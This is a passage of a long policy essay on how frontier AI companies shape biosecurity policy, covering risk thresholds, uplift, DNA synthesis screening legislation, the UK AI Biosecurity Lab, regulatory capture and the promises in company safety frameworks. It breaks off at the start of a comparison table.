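# AI companies in biosecurity policy: their influence, their voluntary commitments and the biological risk they accept

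## Why AI companies decide how much biological risk to accept

Biosecurity is the work of preventing harm from dangerous pathogens and toxins, whether they are released by accident or on purpose. Governments, laboratories and suppliers of biological materials have done most of it. Since 2023, a small number of frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available, have also taken part. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anyone with an account can learn a good deal of biology from their models, and the companies decide how much.

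Any model release carries some risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that a company deploying a model could, for example, be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the model's help. They saw no sign at the time that companies had set clear limits on how likely and how severe a harm they would accept.

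### Dual use

Biology is a dual-use field, meaning the same knowledge can serve a good or a harmful purpose. A researcher developing a vaccine needs to understand how a virus infects people, and so does someone trying to make the virus more harmful. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity across Google DeepMind's models, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information behind a bioweapon is also the information behind an antidote. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says that the ability of the company's models to reason over biological data could speed up drug discovery but could also help people with minimal expertise recreate a known threat.

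If a developer trains a model to refuse biological questions broadly, the model also turns away doctors, students and vaccine researchers. A narrower refusal depends on knowing who is asking and why, which the question may not reveal. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people may have used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in two of these cases, researchers wanted help with work that enhances viruses in order to study them. Anthropic noted that intent is difficult to determine in such cases, especially when sophisticated users hide their motives.

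### Language models and biological design tools

General language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, work mainly in text. In biology, they summarise the literature, explain techniques or suggest why an experiment went wrong. Biological design tools learn from genetic and protein data and propose sequences or structures. They include Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of proteins, and Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, Stanford University and the chip designer Nvidia trained on more than 128,000 genomes.

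Language models could soon make it easier for people with little training to get the knowledge needed for a biological attack, and future design tools could help someone make a biological agent more harmful or create an entirely new one, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, by the think tank CSIS. In a 2026 podcast from RAND, a US research organisation, the biologist Steph Guerra also raises the risk that AI could help someone get around the controls on materials.

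A frontier developer's decision about its chatbot therefore determines only part of the biological risk from AI. A bioengineering researcher argues in War on the Rocks that the most important tools for designing biological products are specialised models, which cost a fraction as much to build as frontier models, and that slowing down frontier models probably would not hold them back. Bettelheim and Owens report a warning by scientists at six universities that developers often release these specialised models without basic safety assessments. The distinction between general and specialised models is also becoming less clear. In 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5, a general language model, to an automated laboratory and tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures. People still had to keep the laboratory running, according to *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India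 can make it affordable* in the Hindustan Times.

### From information to harm

To carry out a biological attack, someone with a correct answer from a chatbot still needs the materials, the laboratory skill to use them and a way to deliver the weapon, and the attempt can fail at any of those points. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried several times in the 1990s to develop and use biological weapons. CSIS recounts that the cult had millions of dollars and some members with advanced degrees, and that it completed many of the steps, but its efforts failed.

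A language model's score on a written test is weak evidence of how much it would help someone with laboratory work. On a set of 322 virology troubleshooting questions from the non-profit SecureBio, recent language models scored between 55% and 61%, while leading experts who took portions of the test averaged 22%. Yet when another non-profit, Active Site, gave 153 people with minimal experience in biology a series of harmless laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus, access to language models made no significant difference. Four participants with a language model completed the core tasks, compared with five who had only the internet. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports both results.

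The second result cannot exclude a modest effect, because so few people succeeded in either group. The trial also took place in 2025, with older models than those now on sale. A later analysis by SecureBio and RAND, which Homeland Security Newswire summarises, found that the models frequently gave wrong advice. A lack of hands-on know-how was therefore not the only thing holding the novices back, and better models could remove some of the difficulty.

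Physical barriers can weaken too. OpenAI says that access to laboratories and sensitive materials is not an absolute barrier. An article in War on the Rocks estimates that tens of thousands of workers have the relevant laboratory skills and describes the sale of synthetic DNA as the clearest point at which to intervene. The new US policy on screening those sales covers only federally funded science, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

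The researcher David Manheim says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people do not want to commit terrorism, and that those who do seldom have deep biological expertise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that motive and expertise rarely coincide, but worries that a capable model could supply the expertise to people who now have only the motive.

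### Uplift, and what it leaves out

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Researchers usually measure it by comparing a group given the model with a group given only the internet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. The word can also refer to gains in knowledge, such as writing a better plan, or to gains in laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) uses "real uplift" only for gains in laboratory work.

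Suppose that a novice who sets out to make a biological weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding with books and the internet, and a 3 in 10,000 chance with a new model. The uplift sounds alarming when described as threefold, but negligible when described as two extra successes in every 10,000 attempts. Neither figure is enough to judge whether the release is acceptable, because that also depends on how many people try and how much harm a success does.

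The table's figures for those two quantities are also invented. The expected extra deaths per year are the attempts per year multiplied by the added chance of success (2 in 10,000) and by the deaths per success.

| Attempts per year | Extra successes per year | Expected extra deaths per year, if a success kills 10 people | Expected extra deaths per year, if a success kills 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
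| 5 | 0.001 (one in 1,000 years) | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 0.1 (one in 10 years) | 1 | 100,000 |

The uplift is the same in every cell, but the outcomes differ by a factor of up to ten million. The calculation also assumes that the number of attempts stays fixed, which it may not. Guerra's account of uplift includes lower motivational barriers, so more people might try if a model makes success look more likely. If attempts doubled from 5 to 10 while the chance of success tripled, expected successes would rise sixfold.

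The added risk also depends on who receives the help. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors gain information but remain limited by their expertise and by physical execution, whereas states and well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms but more in absolute terms. For example, if the model raised a skilled team's chance of success from 20% to 25%, the uplift would be only 1.25 times, but it would mean 500 extra successes per 10,000 attempts, compared with two for the novice.

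### Thresholds, tolerance and residual risk

A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability that triggers safeguards or a halt. In the invented example, a company might require extra safeguards for any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of success. The model meets that threshold in all four cells of the table.

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, whatever the model's abilities. If the limit were 10 expected extra deaths a year, the model would pass in the column where a successful attack kills 10 people and fail in the column where it kills a million. A risk threshold is more direct than a capability threshold but harder to use, because nobody knows which column describes the world. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the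 capability thresholds. Capability is easier to test, but it is a proxy for risk, which also depends on the number of malicious actors, their means and society's preparedness. OpenAI's 2023 framework used the term more loosely, applying "risk thresholds" to what were capability thresholds under these definitions.

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk a company or a society is prepared to accept, and thresholds should follow from it. To set the limit of 10 deaths in the example, someone must weigh those deaths against the cures and other benefits the model might bring, and a different person could reasonably choose 1 or 0.01.

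Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. If the novice's chance of success is 1 in 10,000 without the model and 3 in 10,000 with it, and refusals, monitoring and account bans lower the second figure to 1.2, the model then adds 0.2 in 10,000, a tenth of what it added before. If five people try each year and each success kills a million people, expected extra deaths fall from 1,000 a year to 100, and the release still fails the test even though the safeguards work well.

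The last term is the release condition, the form in which a developer makes a model available. There are four main ones:

- internal only, where the developer's own staff use the model;
- trusted access, where vetted users get capabilities that the developer blocks for the public;
- a public service, where anyone can use the model but the developer can monitor and refuse;
- open weights, where anyone can download the model's parameters, modify them and run the model outside the developer's control.

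The novice in the example could not use an internal model unless someone stole or leaked it. If the weights are open, a user can remove the safeguards, and the figure of 3 in 10,000 applies again. Capability thresholds alone therefore do not determine how much risk a company accepts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that company frameworks specify what developers must do as capability rises but little about who may have access to it. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all now run trusted access programmes.

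### Who decides today

In practice, the developer of an AI model decides how much biological risk to accept. It runs or commissions the tests, chooses the safeguards and sets the condition for release. It does this under a frontier safety framework that it wrote, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Governments also test some models, in the United States through what Bettelheim and Owens describe as voluntary consultations.

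The American testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could suppress findings the industry dislikes; others think it could bring the centre more prominence and money. Britain is spending an additional £120 million on its AI Security Institute, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most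 powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it gives no figure for how much biological risk is too much.

The arrangement took shape within about three years. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. That year, 16 companies promised in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks. In February 2025 OpenAI warned that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 that May, and in July OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, as a precaution. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026), but it had not released the text by September (CBS News, *White House framework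 for testing AI models remains hidden*). Also in September, President Trump asked leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact. On 24 October the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026).

Companies hold much of this power by default. A developer sees a model's abilities before anyone else and controls access to it, and no public authority has set a limit on the risk the developer may accept. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds, but concede that risk estimates are still highly unreliable. This makes a legal limit hard to write and even harder to enforce.

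### Asking, promising and accepting

An AI company's requests to governments, its promises and the risk it accepts are separate matters, as OpenAI shows. The company has asked US policymakers to give the federal testing centre more money and support. *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons* (Jackson, 2025) reports that OpenAI has also promised not to release a model until it is satisfied that it has mitigated the risks. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has done enough, and the promise sets no numerical limit on risk. Outsiders can see how much risk the company accepts only from what it releases, to whom and with which safeguards. A developer could campaign for strict laws, keep all its promises and still release a model whose remaining risk the public would reject if asked.

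## How AI companies have influenced biosecurity policy

A company influences policy when a government acts differently because of it. The government may do something it would not otherwise have done, or act sooner or in a different way. A company and a government can also want the same thing without the company having influenced policy. If a chief executive asks for a law that officials are already drafting, the request may have changed nothing.

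To tell which of the two has happened, an investigator would need to know what officials had planned before the company spoke, as well as the order of events. They would also look for a link between the request and the decision, such as a meeting, a draft or a passage of law in the company's own words. Governments seldom publish such material. Influence can also prevent a rule from being written, which leaves even less evidence.

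### Testimony to the US Senate

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee about a six-month study of biological risk that Anthropic had carried out with outside specialists. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon required knowledge that people could not find with a search engine or in textbooks, and that AI models could already supply part of it, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards, models would supply all of it within two to three years. He asked Congress for a system to test and audit new models, and for money to improve how their capabilities are measured.

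Anthropic published only an outline of the study, so the senators had to take its findings largely on trust. But the subject was not new to Congress. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists the main US policy actions on synthesis screening, in which sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA check their customers and what they order. In October 2022, nine months before Amodei testified, Representative Anna Eshoo urged the White House to address the biosecurity risks of AI. Members of Congress introduced gene synthesis bills on 18 and 21 July 2023, just before the hearing.

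In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that addressed DNA screening and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The reporting requirement is more likely to reflect Anthropic's influence, because it resembles what Amodei had requested in testimony three months earlier, whereas the health department had been revising its guidance on DNA screening since 2022. Other companies and researchers were asking for similar things, though, so the resemblance is weak evidence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and any effect the testimony had through it was short-lived.

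### The 2025 AI Action Plan

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan. Several companies published their comments, so their requests can be compared with what they got. Anthropic asked the government to keep the federal AI Safety Institute, since renamed, and to strengthen its ability to test models for national security risks. In support, it cited its own finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improved at tasks relevant to biological weapons. OpenAI gave more space to other subjects, including copyright, export policy and relief from state AI laws.

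The plan, published in July 2025, includes a short passage on biosecurity. It would require federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders, and suppliers would share data about suspicious customers. The federal testing centre would build and update tests of national security risks. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the conservative think tank AEI, says the plan treats gene synthesis screening as a critical safeguard.

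The passage on testing is close to what Anthropic requested, but officials had been working on such tests since 2024 under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies' support may have helped the institute survive a change of president, which would count as influence, but the published documents are not enough to show that it did.

The passage on screening has a clearer origin, which is earlier government policy. The White House issued a screening framework in April 2024, which ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes as a condition of federal life sciences funding. On 5 May 2025, two months before the Action Plan, President Trump signed an order that gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order also aimed to extend screening to research without federal money. An estimated 25% of human pathogen research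 in the United States falls into that category, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

### Standards and staff

AI companies have probably influenced biosecurity policy most clearly through their frontier safety frameworks, because a government with no method of its own for judging a danger may adopt the one companies already use. These frameworks came before the Seoul commitments of 2024, and California has since made them compulsory for large developers. Governments now ask for documents in which the developer itself decides how much biological risk is too much. The companies are not solely responsible for this approach, since the non-profit now called METR developed much of the idea. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, also publishes shared guidance on biological safety.

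DNA manufacturers also tried to influence biosecurity policy two decades ago. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that seven of them formed a consortium in 2006 to harmonise their biosecurity practices and lobby for regulation they considered sensible. That December, a federal advisory board recommended mandatory common standards for screening, record-keeping and customer checks. An interagency group preferred voluntary guidelines, which officials could update more easily and which needed no new regulator. The health department issued voluntary guidelines in 2010.

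Companies that write their own standards may be tempted to choose ones that cost less to meet. In 2009, two of the largest makers of synthetic DNA proposed screening orders with a faster, automated check that involved no human review. Critics said it was less effective than what many firms already did, and the two companies withdrew the proposal within months.

People also carry ideas between AI companies and governments when they change jobs. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Such moves give governments technical knowledge they would struggle to find elsewhere, and give companies staff who know how officials think. They are evidence that companies have access to government, but neither appointment by itself shows that a company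 changed a government decision about biology.

### The June 2026 letter

The companies' most visible intervention in biosecurity is an open letter to US legislators, which GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) dates to 3 June 2026. Two think tanks, the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the nonpartisan Institute for Progress, organised it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*).

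More than 120 people signed FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang of Meta. Eleven signatories work for these companies or for OpenAI's foundation, and about as many work for makers of synthetic DNA, such as Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies. Most of the others are life scientists, biosecurity specialists and former officials, including Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Gerald Parker, who once ran biosecurity policy at the White House.

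The organisers also had links to established biosecurity groups. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the non-profit Sentinel Bio published its own strategy for securing the DNA supply chain that same month on the Institute for Progress's website. Two of Sentinel Bio's co-founders signed the letter.

The signatories asked for three duties on companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA or the machines that make them:

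- to check requests for sequences of concern, meaning genetic sequences associated with dangerous pathogens or toxins;
- to verify that the customer is legitimate before shipping;
- to record orders and sequence data, so that investigators can trace a threat that the first check missed.

They wanted Congress to act in its current session, and they invited states to consider their own requirements in line with existing federal and industry guidelines.

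The signatories did not ask for any measures from AI developers, such as model tests, safeguards or conditions on release. They cited AI mainly as a reason for urgency. They wrote that AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields, but they called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed". Amodei signed that assessment almost three years after he had warned the Senate that models might soon supply all the missing knowledge.

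There are two plausible explanations for the omission of AI models, and both may be true. One is that it suited the companies, which could support a popular safety measure without any burden on themselves. The other is that including models would have broken up the coalition. The signatories include Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, and Nathan Lambert and Aviya Skowron, who work on open AI models. They might well have refused to endorse controls on models, and the text states that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". If an early draft proposed duties on developers, it would show who removed them.

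### The Cotton-Klobuchar bill

The letter's immediate purpose was to support an existing bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S.3741), which Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced on 29 January 2026. *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026) presents the bill as a way to keep American biotechnology safe and competitive. Josh Wentzel of FAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez he hoped Congress would pass the bill once it saw that the AI and DNA industries agreed.

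The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to issue binding rules, but it would place no duties on AI developers. The department would keep a list of sequences of concern, audit suppliers and test them at random intervals with simulated suspicious orders. It could exempt clearly harmless products and would have to review the rules at least every two years.

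The White House issued a separate policy on 5 November 2026 to replace the 2024 framework. NTI notes that it came 15 months after the deadline and will not fully apply until October 2027.

| | June 2026 letter | S.3741 as introduced | White House policy, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA and makers of synthesis machines | The same, if they sell to people in the United States | Recipients of federal life sciences funding and their suppliers |
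| Checks on orders and customers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Record-keeping | Yes | No explicit clause | At least eight years |
| Penalties | None proposed | Up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility |

The letter cannot have caused the bill, which is four months older. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) traces part of the bill's inspiration to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a body that advises Congress. By August 2026, 32 standalone bipartisan bills contained recommendations from the commission, according to its newsletter (NSCEB, 2026). The advocacy group ARI (2026) points to another source, the request for legislation in President Trump's order of May 2025. Biosecurity organisations also supported the bill before the AI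 companies did. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised it on 5 February, and NTI endorsed it.

The letter attracted attention in Congress, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, a briefing for legislators, quotes it. The signatories also asked for record-keeping, on which S.3741 has no explicit clause, so whether legislators add one would be a better test of the letter's effect. If they do, the letter will be a plausible cause, though not the only one, because federal advisers recommended record-keeping in 2006. The White House policy is even weaker evidence of the letter's influence, because Trump had ordered it a year before the letter and the signatories were asking for a law.

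By mid-November 2026 Congress had not passed S.3741, which had gone to the Senate commerce committee. A related House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to *H.R. 10197* (2026) on the legislative tracker PolicySoup. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and aims for enactment early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

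The House has passed a milder bill, H.R. 3029, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. The bill supports voluntary standards for DNA synthesis, and the committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* promotes it as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation", almost the opposite of what the letter asked for. Congress has not yet passed a mandatory screening law, even though the letter had eleven signatories from the richest AI companies and the backing of most of the biosecurity establishment.

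Even a bill that passes might need revision soon. Most screening compares orders with known pathogens and toxins, and *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports analysts' concern that AI design tools could produce harmful sequences that resemble none of them. The critics would like suppliers to consider a sequence's function as well as its similarity to known threats.

### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

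In Britain, AI companies are contributing resources to the new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will first work on detecting biological threats early and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office has committed £100 million of public money. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and may also give access to its models.

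Two-thirds of the £300 million headline figure is therefore help in kind. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, emphasises that the companies are not giving cash. The face value of a computing credit reflects the price a company charges, which may be well above what the computing costs the company. Stan also found that the announcement did not give a director, site or start date, or say over what period the government would spend its £100 million.

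The arrangement could make the lab dependent on its suppliers. If it used the full £200 million over four years, it would have to find £50 million a year when the agreements ended, or do less. Its scientists would by then have built software and habits around particular models, so moving to a competitor would take time and money. The companies could also withdraw a model or change the conditions of access, unless the agreements prevent it.

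The lab will work with the medicines regulator to inform the regulation of AI-designed medicines, a field in which both Anthropic and OpenAI have commercial interests. Anthropic has bought a drug discovery start-up, Coefficient Bio, and OpenAI launched a life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, in April 2026 with Amgen and Moderna among its early partners, as Teran describes. Lab staff who rely on the two companies for their daily tools might hesitate to recommend something the companies would dislike, even if nobody asked them to hold back.

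Several facts make this less worrying. The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, and having several suppliers gives it some bargaining power. Its announced tasks do not include judging whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models are safe to release. It also does not replace the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government. The government could reduce the remaining risk by publishing the agreements, guaranteeing the lab's right to publish unwelcome findings and keeping enough cash in reserve to switch to another supplier.

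It is not publicly known whether the companies' offers persuaded the government to create the lab or only made an existing plan larger. Persuading the government to create it would be influence on policy, but even enlarging an existing plan would put the companies in a position to influence policy later.

### The regulatory-capture argument

Economists speak of regulatory capture when a government ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often want regulation, because it can keep competitors out. Critics of AI companies apply the idea to biosecurity in roughly this form:

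1. AI companies supply much of the evidence that AI makes biological attacks more likely.
2. They propose rules whose costs fall on others.
3. They gain when rivals and developers of open-weight models bear those costs.
4. A government that relies on them will therefore tend to write rules that protect their business at the public's expense.

The claim about evidence is true of the models themselves, but much less true of synthesis screening. Only Anthropic, for example, could have written its September 2026 report on suspected misuse. But Epstein and colleagues describe a 2004 proposal by the Harvard biologist George Church for suppliers to screen every order and governments to license synthesis equipment. Federal advisers recommended mandatory standards in 2006, nine years before OpenAI existed. Independent researchers also produce evidence that the companies do not control, such as Active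 Site's 2025 laboratory trial with novices. A government can justify synthesis screening without relying on anything an AI company tells it, but it would have to rely on the companies much more to set rules for a particular unreleased model.

The June letter fits the second premise well, since AI companies asked for obligations on DNA manufacturers. But manufacturers asked for them too. Jason Gammack, Ansa's chief executive, explains why in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money and delays some orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the business. Mandatory screening would remove that advantage. The motive is commercial, but the rule would still make the market safer.

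Quartz reports that opponents of mandatory screening argue that compliance could burden smaller companies and that deciding which sequences are dangerous is subjective. Mehta and Hopkins accept that large suppliers can comply more easily and could benefit from the rules. In this case, DNA companies are the ones that might capture regulation. Mehta and Hopkins suggest public technical standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that a small firm need not build its own system.

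Some AI companies have also supported laws that regulate them. Anthropic backed California's 2025 requirement that large developers publish safety frameworks. This support is weaker evidence of sincerity because Anthropic already published such a framework, so the law required little change. The companies do not act as a bloc. OpenAI opposed a stricter Californian bill in 2024, and Jason Kwon, the executive who set out its objections, later signed the June letter.

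DNA screening gives a frontier developer almost no cost advantage over open-weight competitors, because suppliers check orders regardless of which model the customer used. Good screening may also weaken the case for restricting open weights, since dangerous information is less useful to someone who cannot get the materials. If AI companies have an interest in screening, it more likely concerns who is responsible for preventing misuse. Developers can more easily defend releasing more capable models when DNA suppliers reliably stop dangerous orders.

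The argument is stronger against rules for AI models. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a company earning $10 billion and 20% from one earning $50 million. A company that runs its own service could meet a duty to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model, but a developer that releases its model's weights could not. The risk might still justify such a rule, but it would be reasonable to give less weight to testimony from companies that stood to gain from it.

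### Biologists who think the danger overstated

Regulatory capture would matter more if the companies were exaggerating the danger, and some scientists doubt that AI adds as much as the companies suggest. In March 2024 a group of protein designers, including the later Nobel laureate David Baker, said that the benefits of current AI tools for protein design far outweighed the potential for harm. They also promised to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, and Baker signed the June 2026 letter. Scientists can evidently consider the models fairly safe and still think that the DNA supply chain is too loosely controlled.

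Other sceptics doubt that screening achieves much. Epstein and colleagues cite biosecurity professionals who point out that ordering short pieces of DNA is only the start of a complicated process, and that there are other ways to obtain a pathogen. Past attacks give some support to the view that the threat is small, since biological agents account for 0.02% of past terrorist attacks, according to a study that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. But that figure measures how often such attacks have happened, and most of the concern is about a rare attack with a pathogen that spreads.

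These doubts weaken the case for restricting models more than the case for screening. An unnecessary screening rule costs suppliers some money and takes some of researchers' time. Restricting AI's help with biology could slow medical research, and the loss would be hard to see.

### Evidence that would separate capture from sincere advocacy

A company can sincerely support a policy and still profit from it. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this in 1983 with American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on principle, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more. Finding a commercial motive therefore reveals little about whether an AI company is sincere, since these companies nearly always have one. It is more useful to look at what they do when their commercial interest conflicts with their stated concern.

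S.3741 could provide such a case if a senator proposed an amendment requiring AI developers to report suspicious biological requests to the authorities, just as the new White House policy requires DNA screeners to report flagged orders. A company that supported the bill before the amendment and worked against it afterwards would look more like a bootlegger. It might have honest objections, such as users' privacy, but it should then be able to offer an alternative that would also burden it.

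The details of the rules that companies request would also help distinguish sincere proposals from those designed to exclude competitors. A sincere proposal would base developers' duties on what their models can do in tests, and would apply to the proposer's own models. A proposal designed to exclude competitors might require the same paperwork from every developer, however weak its models, or exempt a type of release that only the largest companies use. If governments published companies' private drafts, researchers could compare them with the final text.

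How a company treats unwelcome evidence also helps show whether it believes the danger is real. A company that does has reason to pay for independent trials and to publish those that find no uplift, because a false alarm would waste effort on the wrong defences. One that wanted only to raise alarm would publicise just the frightening results. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need a list of studies registered before the results were known.

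US law requires lobbyists to file public reports every quarter listing the bills they worked on and their total spending. Lobbyists don't have to disclose which side they took or how much they spent on each bill. If the sponsors reintroduce mandatory screening in 2027, the reports will show which of the AI companies that signed the letter are also lobbying on the bill, but not whether they are trying to strengthen it.

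## What companies have promised, and how the promises changed

AI companies usually publish promises about their own models in frontier safety frameworks. These promises can take effect as soon as they are published, whereas a government can take years to answer a company's request for rules. The frameworks mix real commitments with statements that bind no one, and the two are easy to confuse.

A self-binding commitment is a promise by which a company limits its own future choices. It has four parts:

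- a trigger, the event or finding that brings the promise into force;
- a required action, specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company took it;
- a named decision-maker, who judges whether the trigger has occurred and whether the action is adequate;
- a cost that the company bears if it breaks the promise.

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised to pause training if a model in training became at least as capable as one that needed stronger security than the company had. The pause would last until that security was in place. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether the safeguards were good enough. The policy set no penalty for breaking the promise, so any consequences would have come from the reaction of staff, customers and the public.

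A statement of intent describes something a company wants to achieve, such as a better way of testing its safeguards by a certain date, and a company that misses the date has fallen short of a goal. A forecast is weaker still, because a company whose forecast fails has made a wrong prediction but has not broken a promise. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommended standard for known biological weapons but says it cannot guarantee this.

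Describing a current practice doesn't commit a company to continuing it. Meta explains in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* that its evaluations can combine automated tests, human testers and uplift studies. It could use a different mix next year and still follow the framework.

### The Seoul commitments

The promise with the most signatories is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

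The commitments require a strong action once a trigger is met, but each company defines its own trigger. A company willing to accept a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophic attack each year could sign, and so could one willing to accept no more than 1 in a million. Each company also chooses its own decision-maker, and the commitments carry no penalty for breaking them.

Some signatories did not publish a framework. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted 12 companies with a published policy in December 2025, ten months after the Paris summit. All 12 had signed the Seoul commitments, but the other eight signatories had no policy on METR's list.

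### What the frameworks have in common

METR also recorded which elements each of the 12 policies contained.

| Element | Policies that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
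| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that tries to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All 12 companies explained how they might change their policies, but a third gave no conditions for halting development. Only six gave conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Eleven of the 12 policies address biological weapons in some form. The exception is that of the Canadian company Cohere, which concentrates on harms such as malicious software and discrimination.

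The count treats a weak version of an element the same as a strong one. For example, METR lists xAI among the companies with capability thresholds, although xAI says it "may utilize" its numerical thresholds. The count also predates important rewrites by Anthropic and Meta.

The next table shows the four parts of a commitment for each of five companies. The entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI describe the frameworks in force in December 2025.

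| Company and framework | Trigger | Required action | Who decides | Cost of a breach, as written |
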